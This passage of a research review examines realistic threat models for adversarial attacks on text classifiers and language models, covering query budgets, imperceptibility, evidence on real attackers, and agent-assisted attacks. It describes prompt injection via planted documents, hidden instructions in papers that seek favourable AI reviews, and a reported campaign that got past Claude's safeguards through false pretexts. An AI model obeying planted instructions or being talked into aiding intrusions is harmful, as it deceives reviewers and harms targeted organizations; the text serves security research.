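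| Human reader | Must understand and believe the message | Must understand the comment | None except the attacker | Preferably none |
| Other defences | Checks on senders, links and volume | Account limits, user reports and moderators | Filters on prompts and replies, account bans | Limits on what the agent may do, requests for confirmation |

None of these attackers can normally send vectors to the server, and all four can get what they want with words.

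The spammer's main problem is scale. A search that takes hundreds of queries for each message costs too much if few recipients respond, and a trick that appears in a million messages soon gives the filter a pattern to recognize. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that optimizing an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks".

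An attacker who plants text in a document can open their own account with the same assistant and test the text until it works, so limiting queries from the victim's account doesn't restrict them. The damage depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only summarize a document may give a false summary, while one that can also send email might reveal private data.

### How many systems outsiders can query

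For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with the systems they worked on. Outsiders could query the model in 39.5 percent of cases and could not in 48.1 percent. The model itself was publicly available in 7.7 percent.

White-box evasion requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs to the working system. Only 4.1 percent of respondents, or about 11 people, reported both. Black-box evasion was possible in 34.6 percent of cases. The respondents also estimated how many queries an outsider could make.

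| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

(The 36.5 percent who allowed no queries don't match the 48.1 percent who said that outsiders couldn't query the model, so these figures are approximate.)

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research threat models are "too generous" to attackers. Of the 11 black-box evasion papers they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8 percent of respondents reported. But this comparison understates how widely the attacks apply, because an attack that needs 600 queries also works on any system that allows more. At least 24.1 percent of respondents reported such a system. The criticism applies better to the 52 percent whose systems allowed fewer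 than 100 queries or none. Another 7.4 percent of systems accepted outsiders' inputs without showing them the result, so an attacker could use only blind or transfer attacks.

The survey gives each system equal weight, so an internal tool with ten users counts as much as a chatbot with millions. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and the answers cover every kind of AI, not only text models. The 4.1 percent figure may also understate what attackers can learn, because almost half of the respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and an attacker may be able to download the original model.

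### Whether people must overlook the change

Research on images usually requires an adversarial example to look the same as the original, and many researchers who study text adopted a similar rule. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* says that a practical attack on text must be imperceptible and grammatical. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also calls imperceptibility necessary.

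In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues questioned the rule that an attacker's changes must be unnoticeable. They looked for real situations in which an attacker would need to follow it, and found that it rarely matched a security need. Attackers can often choose their own starting point. Someone who receives a spam email has never seen an earlier draft, so it doesn't matter whether the two look alike.

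Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make the same argument for text. A person who wants to post an insult needs to get it past the filter and have readers understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore give top priority to fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning, and saving queries and computation. They rank small changes and fluent writing below these.

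To imitate such attackers, they wrote a program that applies simple rules. It inserts a space or another character into a word, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds distracting words at the beginning or end of the text. It has access only to the classifier's decision. The table compares it with two attacks that replace words and use the classifier's scores. Each entry gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

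| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Unverified product reviews | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Spam email | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Sensitive business email | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

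The simple rules didn't always succeed most often, but they needed far fewer queries than BERT-Attack. An older attack that misspells words did even better on the tweets, succeeding 85.4 percent of the time with about 22 queries. None of these attacks had much success on spam. TextFooler had done far better on film reviews, so an attack's success on film reviews is a poor guide to the danger it poses to a spam filter.

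Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply that some attackers do have to convince a reader. A fake review must persuade customers after it gets past the website's filter, and a phishing email must look plausible to someone who may have learned to watch for bad writing. In such cases, the changes can be visible, but the reader must not suspect that a computer made them.

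Readers can often tell that a synonym attack has altered a text. Tonni and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read a mixture of original and altered sentences from film reviews. They correctly identified 69.2 percent of the sentences that TextFooler had altered, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nine of ten judges believed that a person wrote a sentence describing a film as "hampered by its predictable plot". Only three did after TextFooler changed the phrase to "restrained by its predictable conspiring" and made further changes. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a documentation page for the TextAttack toolkit, reports from the same study that 38 percent of the changes made by two synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors.

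In the largest study of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about texts from published attacks and judged the attacks impractical where humans are involved. They distinguish validity, whether readers still see the intended meaning, from naturalness, whether readers believe a person wrote the text. An insult that readers no longer recognize as an insult fails on validity, and a clumsy phishing email fails on naturalness.

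This conclusion applies only to text altered by existing programs. A person who writes "st.upid" by hand produces an insult that readers still understand, and it doesn't have to look natural to them. Study participants also know they are looking for signs of alteration, unlike someone skimming email, so the study may overstate how often real readers would become suspicious.

Many systems process text that no one but the author reads. Software may reject a job application before anyone opens it, and a chatbot user is the only person who sees the prompt. Requiring natural-looking text when testing these systems excludes attacks that would work. A tester should require only what the attack needs from a human reader. An insult has to be understood and a phishing email has to be believed, but a prompt that only a machine reads doesn't have to be either.

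### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers mostly guess, because guessing takes few resources and often works. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The search term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined pages that a security company's phishing detector had processed in July 2022. The detector uses image classifiers to look for things such as company logos and login forms. Among pages imitating the 40 most common targets, it had marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these and stopped when they had 100 that might be adversarial examples.

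The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16. On some pages they misspelled words such as "password". The researchers found no evidence that anyone had computed a gradient, though they couldn't rule it out.

A 2021 contest helps explain why attackers might prefer their own expertise. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see the detectors' scores. Four teams evaded every detector on every page. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries but submitted their last page on day 42. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, apparently by automating the work.

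Apruzzese and colleagues take this as evidence that counting queries leaves out human effort. They probably overstate the winners' effort, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did and may not have worked on all 42 days. But the contest shows that two teams can reach the same result with very different combinations of queries and human effort.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that attackers avoid gradients, applying it to software that detects network intrusions. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim, so it isn't independent evidence. It does offer reasons why attackers might avoid gradients, since outsiders normally have neither the model's parameters nor a way to query it.

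### Attacks that leave no record

An altered text doesn't show how the attacker chose the change. "Terrific" in place of "good" could come from HotFlip, trial and error or a thesaurus. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. At the end of a 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In their poster, they call for forensic methods that could trace an adversarial example to the technique that produced it.

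The phishing study also examined only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it was unlikely to include the strongest attacks. If an attacker had optimized a phishing page until the detector confidently classified it as legitimate, the page would not have gone to an analyst. Incident databases similarly omit attacks unless someone notices them, understands them and publishes a report.

Published tools weaken the argument that attacks take too much effort to be realistic. A person who installs TextAttack can run attacks such as TextFooler without understanding how they work. But such a tool doesn't supply the target's parameters, and many of its attacks need scores that a moderation system never shows. Free tools are therefore most useful to attackers who already have good access to the target, or who hope that text that fools a substitute model will also fool the target.

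Whether attackers use gradients may also matter less than the dispute suggests. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute them, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could run much the same search by choosing candidates at random and keeping the best. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, the best method without gradients did about as well as the standard gradient-guided one. Even if no attacker computed gradients, a company would still have to defend against automated search.

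The evidence from 2022 makes it unlikely that gradient attacks were common against the phishing detector, since simple tricks still worked. We can infer little from it about whether a few skilled attackers used gradients, or what others would do if the simple tricks stopped working.

### What attackers of language models have used

Threat models for language models have changed in the opposite direction from the one Grosse and colleagues recommend. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that they have become "more permissive". Researchers used to limit how much an attacker could change an image, but they now let an attacker write almost any prompt. They also allow attackers to fine-tune a model or remove parts of it. Testing a classifier this way would be pointless, because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining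 it, but an attacker who wants harmful information from a language model can accept damage to its other abilities.

Letting an attacker write any prompt is realistic for a chatbot, because its users have no original text to stay close to. Letting an attacker fine-tune the model is realistic for open-weight models and for services that offer fine-tuning to customers, but not for an ordinary chat window. Whether a permissive threat model is realistic therefore depends on the attacker. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand models better, since an unrealistic attacker can still help researchers understand models.

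People writing prompts by hand reportedly still outperform automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Successful prompts often rely on a conversation over several turns or on social persuasion, which are hard to express as a loss for a program to minimize.

Defences do poorly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. It considered attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see output scores and those who see only the generated text. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The results show that the original evaluations were too weak, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed, because the attackers had time, skill and many attempts.

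Reports of real incidents describe simpler methods. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers on a public preprint site that contained hidden instructions to AI systems. The instructions asked for favourable reviews, and some authors had used white text or tiny letters to hide them from human readers. These authors needed neither gradients nor access to the reviewers' systems. They did need to keep people from noticing the instructions, but they hid whole sentences in plain language and did not try to keep the change small.

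In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations. According to the company, the group got around Claude's safeguards mainly by lying about who it was and what the work was for.

Both cases fit the claim that attackers use the easiest method that works. They have the same weakness as the older evidence, though, because hidden sentences are easy to find once someone searches for them, and a provider can recognize a false story in its logs more easily than it can recognize an optimized text.

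### When an AI agent does the searching

AI agents could reduce the expertise and working time an attack requires. In the phishing contest, the winners studied the pages closely and used few queries, while the fourth team apparently automated its attack and used about 30 times as many. An agent that uses the results of each attempt to choose the next might need as little human labour as the fourth team and as few queries as the winners. The rewording attack PAIR already automates part of this process.

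Attackers have begun to hand such work to AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the hacking campaign. This was mostly conventional hacking rather than a search for adversarial text, but it included the kind of programming that Berlin called the expensive part. An agent that can build and maintain a tool for generating varied spam would remove much of the labour that he expected to deter attackers.

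Agents also make gradient attacks easier for people without training in machine learning. An agent could download a substitute model, install a toolkit and run the search overnight. Such attacks won't necessarily become more common, because agents make guessing easier too, and an attacker would have a reason to use gradients only if guessing failed or took too many queries.

An agent working through a comment form can still submit only characters, sees only what the website shows, and has to use accounts that the website may block. More searching can also bring diminishing returns. In the malware study, testing more candidates at each step of a gradient-guided attack helped only up to a point.

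The change therefore matters most for systems that allow unlimited queries, as 15.6 percent of those in the survey did, and rely on attackers lacking skill or patience. A system that allows fewer than 100 queries per account still restricts an agent, unless the agent can easily open more accounts.
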